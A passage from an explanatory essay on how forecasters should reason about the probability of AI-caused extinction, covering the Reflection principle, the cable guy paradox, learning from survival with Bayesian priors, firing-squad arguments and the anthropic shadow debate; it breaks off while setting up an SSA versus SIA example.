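One way to restore the averaging rule is to imagine a recorder who would outlive humanity. The recorder shares the forecaster's evidence while she is alive and writes down 100% if humanity goes extinct. The average of the recorder's possible entries is 98% × 18.4% + 2% × 100%, which is 20%.

The drawback is that the forecaster now defers to an imaginary expert, so the rule is no longer about her own opinions. Nobody can check the rule against an archive either, because no archive contains the entries that bring the average up to 20%.

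The alternative is to apply the rule only to survivors. If L is the claim that she is alive at time t, then

P<sub>now</sub>(X | L) = expected value of P<sub>t</sub>(X), given L

In the example, both sides are 18.4%. Survivors can test this version if the forecaster recorded her credence conditional on survival as well as her p(doom).

The weakness of the survivors' rule is that it doesn't constrain the hazard and therefore constrains p(doom) very little. Suppose a second forecaster also expects to hold 18.4% if she survives the year, but puts the year's hazard at 50%. Her p(doom) today should be 59.2%. She satisfies the rule just as well as the forecaster at 20%, although her p(doom) is about three times as high. A government deciding whether to act this year needs to know which of them is right, because it must decide before anyone knows who will survive.

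### The cable guy paradox

A person can be certain that her credence will fall even when nobody's life is at stake. The philosopher Alan Hájek published the standard example in 2005. A cable guy will visit a customer between 8 am and 4 pm, and every moment is equally likely. She can bet at even odds on the morning (up to noon) or the afternoon, each of which has a 50% chance.

If she bets on the morning, she is certain to regret it for a while, because however early he comes, some time will have passed since 8 am, and during that time the afternoon is the better bet. She has no such certainty if she bets on the afternoon. Under a plausible rule, Avoid Certain Frustration, she should not choose an option if she is certain that a rational future self will wish she had chosen the other, unless both options have this drawback. The rule favours the afternoon, even though he is equally likely to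 come in the morning.

If he has not come by the time a fraction r of the morning has gone, her credence in a morning visit is

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

If he has not yet come, her credence that he will come in the morning is 42.9% at nine o'clock, 33.3% at ten, 20% at eleven and zero at noon. If he comes in the morning, it jumps to 100%. Kierland and colleagues check that Reflection gives the right answer at every hour. At ten o'clock, there is a 25% chance that he has already come and her credence is 100%, and a 75% chance that he has not and her credence is 33.3%. The average is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%, which matches her present credence. Her present credence also lies between 33.3% and 100%, so she obeys General Reflection.

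Hájek and Kierland and colleagues all reject Avoid Certain Frustration, but they disagree about why Reflection escapes the same trouble. Hájek's explanation is that Reflection refers to a particular time. The customer knows that her credence will drop below 50% at some time, but she can't name a time when it is sure to be lower, because the cable guy may have arrived by then.

Kierland and colleagues think it hardly matters that she doesn't know when her credence will fall. If God told her that she would one day hold 40%, without saying when, she should hold 40% now. In their view, the problem is that she has no particular lower credence to adopt. The cable guy may come so soon after eight that her credence never gets below 49.9%, so any lower figure she adopted in advance could turn out to be an overreaction. If she were certain that her credence would at some point be under 40%, she could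 not coherently hold 50% today. The cable guy case is possible only because her present 50% is exactly the upper limit of the range she is certain to enter.

Now suppose that the visitor kills the customer when he arrives. There is still a 75% chance that she holds a credence of 33.3% at ten o'clock, but in the other 25% of cases she holds no credence, instead of the 100% she would have held if she had lived. The weighted sum of her possible credences is 25%, which is again p − q, or 50% less 25%. She now breaks General Reflection at a particular time and with a particular figure, since 33.3% is the only credence she can hold at ten. This never happens with the ordinary cable guy. Even so, she has no reason to adopt 33.3% at eight, because she can't be certain of holding it at ten unless she is certain of living until then.

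A lethal visitor also changes the betting. In the ordinary case, a customer who bets on the morning may regret it at first and be glad later, and Kierland and colleagues show that her expected gladness and expected regret cancel out if she weighs them at the end of the day. If the visitor is lethal, she can still feel the regret, but if she wins she won't be alive to be glad. In a footnote, they advise people who will not live to see a bet settled to judge it from their last moment alive. That advice fails for bets on extinction, because nobody can recognize the last moment.

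### Which later times count

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius offered several apparent counterexamples to Reflection. In one, a prisoner without a clock knows that the light in his cell will go out at midnight if a coin landed heads. At half past eleven the light is on however the coin landed. But the prisoner thinks midnight may already have passed, so seeing the light on has lowered his credence in heads below 50%. In the early evening, when he rightly held 50%, he could have predicted this drop.

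In *Stopping to Reflect* (2004), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane replied to Arntzenius that the "later" time in the Reflection principle should be what mathematicians call a stopping time, which means that when the time comes, the person is certain that it has come. Half past eleven is not a stopping time for the prisoner by their definition, because when it arrives, he gives its being half past eleven a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Similarly, an investor can plan to sell her shares on the first day that the price reaches $100, because she will recognize that day when it comes, but she cannot plan to sell on the day the price peaks, because only later prices will show which day that was.

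"When I next record a credence" passes the test, since the forecaster knows when she is writing. But a stopping time may never arrive, and hers won't if extinction comes first. Special Reflection holds whenever the time does arrive. The averaging rule also requires either that the time is certain to arrive or that the histories in which it never does have a value of their own. An outside recorder would give those histories a value of 100%. Without one, those histories add nothing, and the sum is p − q.

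The description "the last credence I will ever record" fails the test. In Chan's model, a 50% risk is spread evenly over ten years and the only news is survival. A forecaster who makes an entry every year unless extinction stops her will write 33.3% after five safe years. If that is her last entry, extinction came in year six, so the right credence given that the entry is her last is 100%. Writing 33.3% was still not a mistake, because she could not know the entry would be her last. An outside historian who collected only the final entries of extinct civilizations would find every one too low.

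### No certainty of reaching a low credence

A forecaster at 20% who is sure that she will eventually reach 10%, because survivors' credences fall on average, is doing what statisticians call reasoning to a foregone conclusion. *When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) gives conditions under which no investigator can choose a hypothesis and design experiments so as to be certain beforehand that its probability will end up lower than it started.

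For extinction, the limit follows from a count of the safe histories. Let b be a target below p, and consider the first time, if there is one, at which the forecaster's credence is b or less. She will recognize that time, so Reflection applies to it, and at least a fraction 1 − b of the histories that get there are safe. But safe histories make up only 1 − p of the total. Therefore

chance of ever reaching b × (1 − b) ≤ 1 − p

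and

chance of ever reaching b ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − b)

A forecaster who starts at 20% has at most an 80/90, or 88.9%, chance of ever getting down to 10%. The chance is at most 55.6% from 50%, and at most 11.1% from 90%. The argument holds even if the forecaster may die, because the count uses only safe histories, and in all of those somebody is alive to hold the credence.

The same limit explains how the cable guy's customer can be certain that her credence will fall without being certain that it will fall to any particular level. From 50%, her chance of reaching 49% is at most 98%, and her chance of reaching 33.3% is at most 75%, which is the chance that the cable guy has not come by ten. The limit approaches 100% as the level approaches 50%, but it is below 100% for every level below 50%.

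Readers of the archive can easily miss this limit. If everyone alive at the deadline learns that the danger is over, every file they can read ends with a risk estimate of zero, as if that result had been certain from the start.

### Bets that nobody may live to settle

Van Fraassen originally argued for Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. By 1995 he no longer relied on such arguments, because he thought their model of decision might be too simple. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* explains how the Dutch book works.

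Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her credence in X will be 50% next year, but she thinks that she would then be panicking and that the right figure would be 20%. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her for $20 that pays $100 if X is true, and the sale counts only if her credence becomes 50%. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her for $50, which she now considers fair, and she has lost $30. She also accepts a side bet that pays her $27 if her credence becomes 50% and costs her $3 if it doesn't, so she loses $3 in total either way.

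This book does not work against the p(doom) forecaster, because she does not expect to panic. Her current credence, conditional on her later holding 50%, is already 50%, so the bookmaker would have to buy and sell at the same price.

The forecaster looks more vulnerable to what van Fraassen calls a double trade. In his example, Piero's son Pierino thinks today that a block is worth three marbles and knows that next year he will think a marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block today, buys them back for nine blocks next year, and ends up eight blocks poorer. Suppose the forecaster buys a ticket today that pays $100 if AI causes extinction before the deadline. Her credence is 20%, so she pays $20. A year later her credence is 18.4%, and she sells the ticket for $18.37. She loses $1.63 in every history in which she is alive to make the second trade.

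In the other 2% of histories, humanity is extinct and her ticket has won, a nominal gain of $80. Her expected loss is 0.98 × $1.63, her expected gain is 0.02 × $80, and both come to $1.60. The loss is therefore certain only if someone leaves extinction out of the possible outcomes. Rescorla objects on similar grounds to van Fraassen's original book, which assumes that the bookmaker always knows the woman's new credence. If her credence becomes 50% and he doesn't notice, he never sells the ticket back, and she ends up $47 ahead if X is false. Rescorla argues that a loss is not sure if it depends on ignoring outcomes like this one.

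If the forecaster alone had died, her heirs could have collected the $80, but extinction leaves no heirs and no bookmaker. A sensible person would pay nothing for a ticket that wins only if nobody is left to spend the money, even if she thought it very likely to win. The price she would pay therefore does not reveal her credence, so a Dutch book that relies on prices to measure credences cannot show that hers is irrational.

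## What survival teaches about the size of the danger

A forecaster's p(doom) can fall after ten safe years for two reasons. Part of the dangerous period may be over, and the safe years may be evidence that the hazard was lower than she had feared. Only the second reason involves learning anything about how dangerous AI is.

### A known hazard with less time to run

Suppose she knows for certain that the hazard is 2% a year for ten years and zero after that. Her p(doom) starts at 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18.3%. After five safe years it is 9.6%, and at the start of the tenth year it is 2%. At the start of each of the ten years, she puts the danger for that year at 2%. Similarly, someone halfway across a minefield who knows how densely the mines are laid has less ground left to cross, but her next step is as dangerous as her first.

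Falk and colleagues gave students a problem that also works this way, in which someone searches an eight-drawer desk for a letter. At the start, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 80%. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the chance after n empty drawers as (8 − n)/(10 − n), which is 4/6, or 66.7%, after four. But the searcher has learned only about this letter and this desk. If she loses another letter tomorrow in the same circumstances, she should start again at 80%.

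### Evidence that the hazard was low

Now suppose she doesn't know the hazard. *Anthropics made easy?*, a forum post on reasoning from one's own existence, says that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, although its author admits to having realised this only a few months before writing the post.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses: that AI poses no extinction risk, and that it poses a 10% risk each year. Her estimate of next year's risk is therefore 5%. Of 1,000 equally likely histories, 500 are safe and 500 are dangerous. After ten years, humanity survives in all the safe histories but in only about 174 of the dangerous ones, because 0.9<sup>10</sup> is 0.349. If she is among the survivors, her credence in the dangerous hypothesis should now be 174/674, or about 26%, and her estimate of next year's risk should be a tenth of that, 2.6%.

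| Safe years | Credence in the dangerous hypothesis | Risk in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 4.1% | 0.4% |

She learns slowly from survival. Her estimate of the risk in the coming year halves after ten safe years, and her credence in the dangerous hypothesis falls below 1% after 44.

If her question has a deadline, learning about the hazard and having less time left both lower her p(doom). With a deadline initially twenty years away, her p(doom) falls from 43.9% to 16.8% after ten safe years. The shorter time alone would have lowered it to 32.6%, a fall of 11.4 points, and learning accounts for the other 15.7. These shares depend on the order of the calculation. If she first revises her view of the hazard and then shortens the time, learning accounts for 21.2 points and the passage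 of time for 5.9.

### How much a safe record should count

Real forecasters rarely have just two hazards in mind. A standard way to spread credence over every hazard h between 0 and 1 is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), in which the weight on each h is proportional to

h<sup>a−1</sup> × (1 − h)<sup>b−1</sup>

Its mean, a/(a + b), is the forecaster's estimate of the risk in the coming year. If the hazard is h, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on h by this chance, so n safe years turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n), and the new estimate is

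a / (a + b + n)

With a prior of Beta(1, 9), the estimate starts at 1/10 and falls to 1/20 after ten safe years. Another prior with the same starting estimate can give a very different answer:

| Prior | Estimated yearly hazard at the start | After ten safe years |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.9% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 5.0% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 9.1% |
| Beta(100, 900) | 10% | 9.9% |

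The sum a + b measures how firmly she holds her opinion, in years of data. At Beta(1, 9), her opinion counts for ten years of data, so ten more years carry as much weight as her original opinion. At Beta(100, 900), it counts for 1,000 years, so ten more years add only 1%.

Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues on Bayesian grounds that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower estimates of the yearly risk. The size of the drop depends on the prior. An estimate that starts at 1% a year falls to 0.6% with a Beta(1, 99) prior but only to 0.94% with a Beta(10, 990) prior.

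Dynomight also imagines taking up chainsaw juggling and declaring it safe after a few months without an accident. A friend replies, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." The friend is right to be unimpressed, but Dynomight gives a different reason: a few months of evidence cannot outweigh strong prior grounds for thinking the hobby dangerous. If each weekend carries a 5% chance of death, a juggler has a 46% chance of surviving fifteen weekends. A friend who was initially 99% sure that the risk was this high, and gave the remaining 1% to the hobby being harmless, should still be 97.9% sure after the juggler survives all fifteen.

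Under the Beta(1, 9) prior, the chance of surviving n years is 9/(9 + n), which approaches zero as n grows. Without a deadline, p(doom) therefore stays at 100%, as it does under a constant hazard, even though the estimated hazard for the coming year falls with each year survived.

You can't tell from a series of recorded hazards whether the forecaster has learned anything. The forecaster at Beta(1, 9) will record 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on for as long as she survives. Another forecaster could record the same numbers because she knows that engineers will make AI safer every year at exactly that rate. The two would disagree only about a new danger of the same kind. If a company builds a new type of AI after ten years, without any of the engineers' improvements, the first forecaster should put its first-year hazard at 5%. The second should put it at 10%, like the searcher who starts again with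 her second letter.

### Twenty near misses

Some people draw the opposite lesson. They think that the more often humanity has narrowly escaped disaster, the more likely the next crisis is to end in one.

Under one hypothesis, a year in which a catastrophe seemed close had a 50% chance of ending in one. Under another, the chance was 5%. The probability of twenty such years without a catastrophe is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, under the first hypothesis and 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 35.8%, under the second. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 375,000 to one in favour of the second hypothesis. A person who sees twenty such years pass without a catastrophe should therefore suspect that most of them were less dangerous than they seemed.

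Near misses can still raise the estimated risk for the coming year, because they are evidence that high-risk years are common. Laplace's rule of succession, which corresponds to a prior of Beta(1, 1), shows how the two effects combine. After N high-risk years in a total of T years, none of them catastrophic, the rule gives

chance that next year is high-risk = (N + 1) / (T + 2)

chance that a high-risk year ends in catastrophe = 1 / (N + 2)

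The estimated risk is the product of the two. Over 80 years, it is 0.61% with no near misses, 0.81% with one, 1.05% with five and 1.16% with twenty. The first near miss raises the estimate by more than the sixth through twentieth combined, and no number of near misses can double it from 0.61%.

The ratio of 375,000 depends on some strong assumptions, including that the two hypotheses are the only ones worth comparing. Twenty escapes practically rule out a 50% chance, but they favour 5% over 10% by a ratio of only 2.9, so they are still quite compatible with a serious danger.

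The calculation also multiplies the yearly chances, which is valid only if each year is an independent test. Crises often share a cause, such as a long confrontation between two governments, so they may share an outcome. If twenty high-risk years amount to only five independent tests, the ratio drops from 375,000 to 25.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that everything depends on one safeguard, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it works in every crisis, and if not, it fails in the first. Beforehand, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving all twenty years, compared with 35.8% if each year carried an independent 5% risk. Survivors would have no reason to reject the single-safeguard hypothesis, but they could conclude that their safeguard was sound.

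That conclusion holds only while the safeguard stays in place. The third assumption, that the chance of catastrophe is constant, fails if, say, a new warning system replaces the one that worked in every past crisis. The record would still support a low estimate of past danger, but we could infer little from it about next year's danger.

### Safe years with weaker AI

A constant hazard is an especially doubtful assumption for AI, because many people who fear extinction expect it to come from systems much stronger than today's. Suppose their hypothesis implies a hazard of only 0.1% a year until such systems exist. The chance of five safe years is then 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or 99.5%, compared with 100% if AI is harmless. The likelihood ratio is 0.995, so a forecaster who started at 50% should move to 49.9%.

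At that rate, she would need 693 safe years to halve the odds on the dangerous hypothesis. If the hazard is 10% a year once the stronger systems arrive, she will learn about twenty times as much from a single safe year at that stage as from the five years before it.

A safe record counts against those who expected the danger early. Let the forecaster start with a 50% credence that AI is harmless, 25% that it already carries a 10% hazard each year, and 25% that the hazard will stay at 0.1% until much stronger systems exist. Five safe years change her credences as follows:

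| Hypothesis | Credence at the start | Chance of five safe years | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 100% | 55.8% |
| Dangerous already | 25% | 59.0% | 16.5% |
| Dangerous later | 25% | 99.5% | 27.8% |

Her credence that AI is dangerous at some stage has fallen from 50% to 44.2%, but her credence in a later danger has risen. Five safe years were almost as likely if the danger comes later as if AI is harmless, so the later danger takes over some of the credence that the early danger lost. Someone who says that the warnings have been wrong so far must therefore check which warnings implied a disaster by now.

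Surviving the five years moves p(doom) very little by itself, but researchers can use that time to test how AI systems behave, and what they find may move it a long way in either direction.

### The prisoner and the firing squad

A more radical objection is that survival would teach nothing even if the hazard had been enormous. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, another forum post, claims that people "can draw basically zero insight about the probability of existential risks" because they can only be alive in worlds where humanity survived.

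Philosophers have examined this reasoning in a debate about the origin of the universe. Life could not exist if certain physical constants had slightly different values, and some people infer that a designer chose them. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that nobody could have observed constants that rule out observers. His critics replied with a story that John Leslie told in 1989. A prisoner faces a firing squad, the marksmen all fire, and he finds himself alive. He naturally wonders whether they meant to miss, although he could not have observed that he was dead.

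Richard Swinburne had told a similar story about a kidnapper who locks his victim in a room with a machine that draws one card from each of ten shuffled packs. Unless all ten are the ace of hearts, the machine will explode and kill the victim before he sees them. Ten aces of hearts appear. The kidnapper tells him there is nothing to explain, since he could not have seen any other draw. But the chance of that draw is less than one in 10<sup>17</sup> if the machine is fair, so the victim has good reason to suspect that it is rigged.

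Sober's argument used likelihoods, the probabilities that rival hypotheses give to the same observation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* explains, he held that a fair comparison must take the selection effect into account, and he described that effect as "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right". For the prisoner, the corresponding comparison is

P(alive | they meant to miss, and he is alive) = 1

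P(alive | they meant to kill, and he is alive) = 1

The likelihoods are equal, so the prisoner's survival favours neither hypothesis. But Sober allowed at that stage that the prisoner might have other information, such as what he knows about firing squads, that would let him interpret his survival without comparing likelihoods.

Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that Sober had counted too much as background knowledge. The selection effect guarantees only that if the prisoner observes anything, he will observe that he is alive. It leaves open whether he will observe anything. The shots determine whether he survives, so his survival belongs with the evidence. The likelihoods then differ greatly, because he was sure to survive if the marksmen meant to miss and very unlikely to if they meant to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Matthew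 Kotzen reached a similar result in 2012 by treating all information about how an observation came about as part of the evidence.

Counting prisoners supports Weisberg. Suppose 100,000 people face firing squads, 1% of the squads mean to miss, and one in every thousand real executions fails by accident. All 1,000 prisoners in the mock executions survive, along with 99 of the other 99,000. If each of the 1,099 survivors guesses that the marksmen meant to miss, 91% will be right. A survivor who followed Sober's first analysis would still put the probability that the marksmen meant to miss at 1%.

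Applied to extinction, that analysis would keep the forecaster's credence in each of the two hypotheses at 50% forever. After a thousand safe years, she would still assign a 50% probability to a hazard of 10% a year, although fewer than one in 10<sup>45</sup> histories with such a hazard last that long.

Sober sometimes compared the selection effect to fishing with a net whose mesh lets every small fish through. A catch of large fish is then no evidence about whether the lake also holds small ones. He assumed, however, that the net would fill whether or not the lake held small fish. A forecaster cannot make the same assumption about extinction, because a larger hazard makes it less likely that anyone survives to observe the result.

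By 2009 Sober had changed his mind about the prisoner but not about the constants. The right background for the comparison is that the prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired. That does not guarantee he will be alive afterwards, so his survival is evidence after all. The constants are different because nobody was alive before they took their values. Sober granted that the matter might look different if the constants could change from moment to moment, since people could then find that they had lived through a change.

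### A credence written before the danger began

A p(doom) forecaster is in the prisoner's position on this question. In 2026 she already existed and could record even odds on the two hazards, 0 and 10% a year. She could also record that her credence in the dangerous hypothesis should be 25.9% if she was alive in 2036. When 2036 comes, she only has to adopt that credence. Even on Sober's later position, she can count the ten years of survival as evidence.

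A forecaster can look up what she wrote, but people who argue from the physical constants have always known that the constants permit life, so they have no earlier belief to consult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one solution is to ask what a rational person would believe if she did not know that the constants were right for life. Bradley Monton, who uses this method, points out that such a person would have to be unaware of her own existence, or at least of being a living thing. Nobody could record an estimate for dangers that preceded all observers, such as asteroid impacts in the distant past, and how to reason about them is still disputed.

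The document also helps her avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she loses it and in 2036 tries to reconstruct her original credence. After ten safe years, the dangerous hypothesis seems about 25.9% likely to her. If she mistakes this for her original credence and updates on the same ten years, she gets 10.8%, which would be the right figure after twenty safe years.

A dated entry from before the danger is also free of the bias that warnings introduce into an archive. If the writer made it before any warning could arrive, it is the same in every history, so survivors read the same entry that she wrote in the histories where no one survived.

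A forecaster needs to record more than her p(doom). Two forecasters can both put the chance of extinction within twenty years at 43.9%, one because she gives even odds to a constant annual risk of 0% or 10%, the other because she is certain the annual risk is a constant 2.85%. After ten safe years, the first should put the chance of extinction in the remaining ten at 16.8%, and the second at 25.1%. The first has almost halved her estimate of the coming year's risk, from 5% to 2.6%, while the second still puts it at 2.85%.

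## The dispute over the anthropic shadow

Scientists estimate the rate of dangers older than humanity from craters and layers of ash, and they can do this only on a planet where their ancestors survived past catastrophes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that such estimates are systematically too low for any catastrophe that can wipe out observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that no observer could find in their own history, and many writers also use the term for the bias that they think follows from it. If the bias is real, it also affects p(doom) forecasters, because they lower their estimates based on a history that only survivors can observe.

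### One eruption in eleven

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already presented the simple model behind the argument. A supervolcano erupts during some past period with probability P. If it erupts, the line of descent that leads to humans survives with probability Q. Ćirković set P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1 for an eruption at least as large as the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago.

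Imagine 1,000 planets with these odds. On 500 of them nothing erupts. The other 500 have an eruption, and the line survives on only 50. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. In general,

P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković divides the true chance by this figure to get what he calls the overconfidence parameter:

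(1 − P + PQ) / Q

With Q at 0.1, the parameter rises towards 10 as eruptions become rarer. The parameter grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. If every eruption is fatal, no inhabited planet has one in its past, however often they happen elsewhere. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

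The critics accept this arithmetic, which calculates what survivors will find in their past from a known chance of a catastrophe. A geologist has to do the reverse and estimate the chance from the past record. The dispute is about whether she should multiply the frequency she observes by 5.5.

### Two attempts to allow for the shadow

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy the whole planet, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. They did not accept life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years as evidence that such events are very rare. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, they argued, all observers would still find themselves in a neighbourhood that had escaped so far.

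They looked instead for evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival. For instance, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole, and people on Earth could have noticed if one had. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because it spreads at the speed of light, so nobody sees it coming. For vacuum decay, they used the Earth's late formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

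Let τ be the average time before such a catastrophe strikes a region. The chance that the region survives to time t is e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. If τ is one billion years, a planet that forms a billion years later than another is only 37% as likely to have observers, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this factor with a model of how fast habitable planets form. They found that if τ were below 2.5 billion years, observers would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as Earth. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on τ is 1.1 billion years. They concluded that a natural catastrophe of this kind is highly unlikely in the next billion years.

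Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used survival as evidence about the natural extinction rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes end a species at a constant yearly rate μ, its chance of lasting t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. Humanity's chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a million at a rate of one in 14,000 per year, and 10% at one in 87,000. They therefore consider a rate below one in 14,000 almost guaranteed and a rate below one in 87,000 likely. The longer record of the genus *Homo* makes a rate below one in 870,000 likely.

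They also worried about survivorship bias. A species may need a long time before its members can study their own past, and if so, any species that gets this far will find a long safe period behind it. They tested several models of this delay and judged that any such bias, or anthropic shadow, was probably too small to affect their bounds.

### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks there is no bias to correct. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he considers Jack, who lives on a planet with a long record of eruptions, none of them fatal. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are, but not how likely they are. Thomas argues in three steps:

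1. Life has survived for a long time, which is evidence that eruptions are rare.
2. Once Jack has taken survival into account, the eruptions he finds in the record are evidence for a chance higher than their frequency.
3. The two effects cancel, so Jack should end up believing that the true chance is close to the observed frequency.

Counting possible histories shows that the cancellation is exact. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/11 or 1/2, nine in ten eruptions are fatal, and Jack's planet has survived eleven periods with exactly one eruption. We start with a million histories for each chance.

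| | Chance 1/11 | Chance 1/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 391,035 | 1,393 | 281 to 1 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption | 38,554 | 537 | 72 to 1 |

Survival alone favours a chance of 1/11 over a chance of 1/2 by 281 to 1. Among surviving histories, a single eruption favours 1/2, because it occurs in 39% of them if the chance is 1/2 but in only 10% if the chance is 1/11. This reduces the ratio to 72 to 1, still in favour of 1/11.

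Someone who threw a coin eleven times and got one head would also favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by 72 to 1, although no throw could have killed anyone. The danger makes no difference because every history in the last row contains one eruption, and that eruption ended nine in ten such histories in both columns.

Thomas accuses the shadow's defenders of base-rate neglect, the mistake of a doctor who reads a test result without asking how common the disease is. They look only at the step from the second row to the third. For a survivor who sees eruptions with frequency f, the chance that best fits this step alone is

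f / (Q + (1 − Q)f)

When f is 1/11 and Q is 0.1, this equals 1/2, as in Ćirković's example. But Jack already knew he had survived, and before he looked at the geological record, he should have been confident that eruptions were very rare.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to catastrophes that nobody can survive. In this case, Jack finds a frequency of zero and should be confident that the chance is close to zero. Zero is probably still an underestimate, because the chance cannot be lower. The same is true of the observed frequency of heads when a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, and no one suspects an anthropic bias there.

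### The barking dog and the Martian

Thomas expects some readers to accept this for coins but not for catastrophes that remove the observer. He therefore changes the coin example into the catastrophe example in small steps and asks at which step the reasoning could change.

Jacob flips a coin repeatedly to estimate its bias. Each time his dog Gemma sees heads, she stays quiet with a known probability Q and otherwise barks. This time she never barks. If the coin landed heads k times, the chance of her staying quiet throughout is Q<sup>k</sup>, whatever the coin's bias. So once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the bias from her silence. In this analogy, heads represent eruptions and a bark represents a fatal one.

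Next, Thomas imagines an observer, Jill, on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth's record and finds some eruptions but no fatal one. She would have been alive to discover a fatal eruption, so her survival cannot bias her evidence, and she should reason as Jacob does.

Although Jack, on Earth, could not have discovered a fatal eruption, he and Jill can know all the same facts about the Earth, Mars and each other. The only relevant thing he knows and she doesn't is that he is Jack. If each of them had known everything except which of the two they were, they should have thought "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" equally likely, whatever the chance of an eruption. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no reason to disagree with her.

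Thomas thinks that false analogies make the shadow seem plausible. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack, because he could have found ten centenarians even if the diet were harmful. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, he would have strong evidence for the diet. Jack did not choose the Earth from a list of survivors, so the first case is a poor analogy for his position. The economist Robert Stambaugh has a similar result about financial assets that survived.

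### What the corrected likelihood leaves out

Thomas also has to explain why the mathematics of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues seems to show a selection effect. Their uncorrected likelihood for an extinction rate μ is

e<sup>−200,000μ</sup>

To allow for selection, they take it as given that humans at some point became able to study their past. In their simplest model this happens after a fixed time s, and the likelihood becomes

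e<sup>−μ(200,000 − s)</sup>

With the correction, only the years after s count as evidence. Under the uncorrected formula, humanity's survival favours a negligible extinction rate over an annual rate of one in 14,000 by more than a million to one. Under the corrected formula, it favours the negligible rate by only about two to one if s is 190,000 years. If s is 200,000 years, humanity's entire past gives no evidence for either rate over the other.

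Thomas objects that the correction discards evidence. That humans survived long enough to become observers is itself a sign of a low extinction rate. The formula also leaves out the fact that they have become observers by now, and not at some later date. If F is the probability that humans would be observers after 200,000 years, given that they survived, then the likelihood of the whole evidence is

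F × e<sup>−200,000μ</sup>

F is the same for every extinction rate, so it has no effect on the comparison between rates. What remains is the uncorrected formula.

This result depends on the assumption that the danger does not affect how quickly observers evolve. Thomas makes that assumption for the risks studied, as do Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, but it can fail. Ćirković gives the example of the Chicxulub impact about 65 million years ago. In his view, humans would not have evolved if the asteroid had been smaller or larger. If observers need catastrophes of a certain size in order to evolve, F depends on how often such catastrophes happen and no longer drops out.

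Thomas raises a similar objection against Tegmark and Bostrom. Taken at face value, 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay at the Earth's site rule out an average time to decay of less than about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's method rules out only averages below 2.5 billion years. On Thomas's view, their limit is safe but weaker than it needs to be.

### Two ways to reason about being an observer

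The comparison with Jill settles the matter only if Jill may treat eruptions like coin flips. That isn't obvious, because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Philosophers have proposed rival rules for such cases, most famously the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA).

- Under SSA, a person reasons as if she were a random member of a class of observers in the actual world. Philosophers call this the reference class.
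- Under SIA, she also considers a world more likely in proportion to the number of observers it contains, because a world with more observers offers more ways for her to exist.

Suppose there is one planet, which can be inhabited for at most two centuries, with the same number of people in each century. It is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. People on a safe planet survive both centuries. On a dangerous one, they have a 50% chance of going extinct at the end of the first. Of 1,000 equally likely histories, 500 are safe, 250 are dangerous and end after one century, and 250 are dangerous but last for two.

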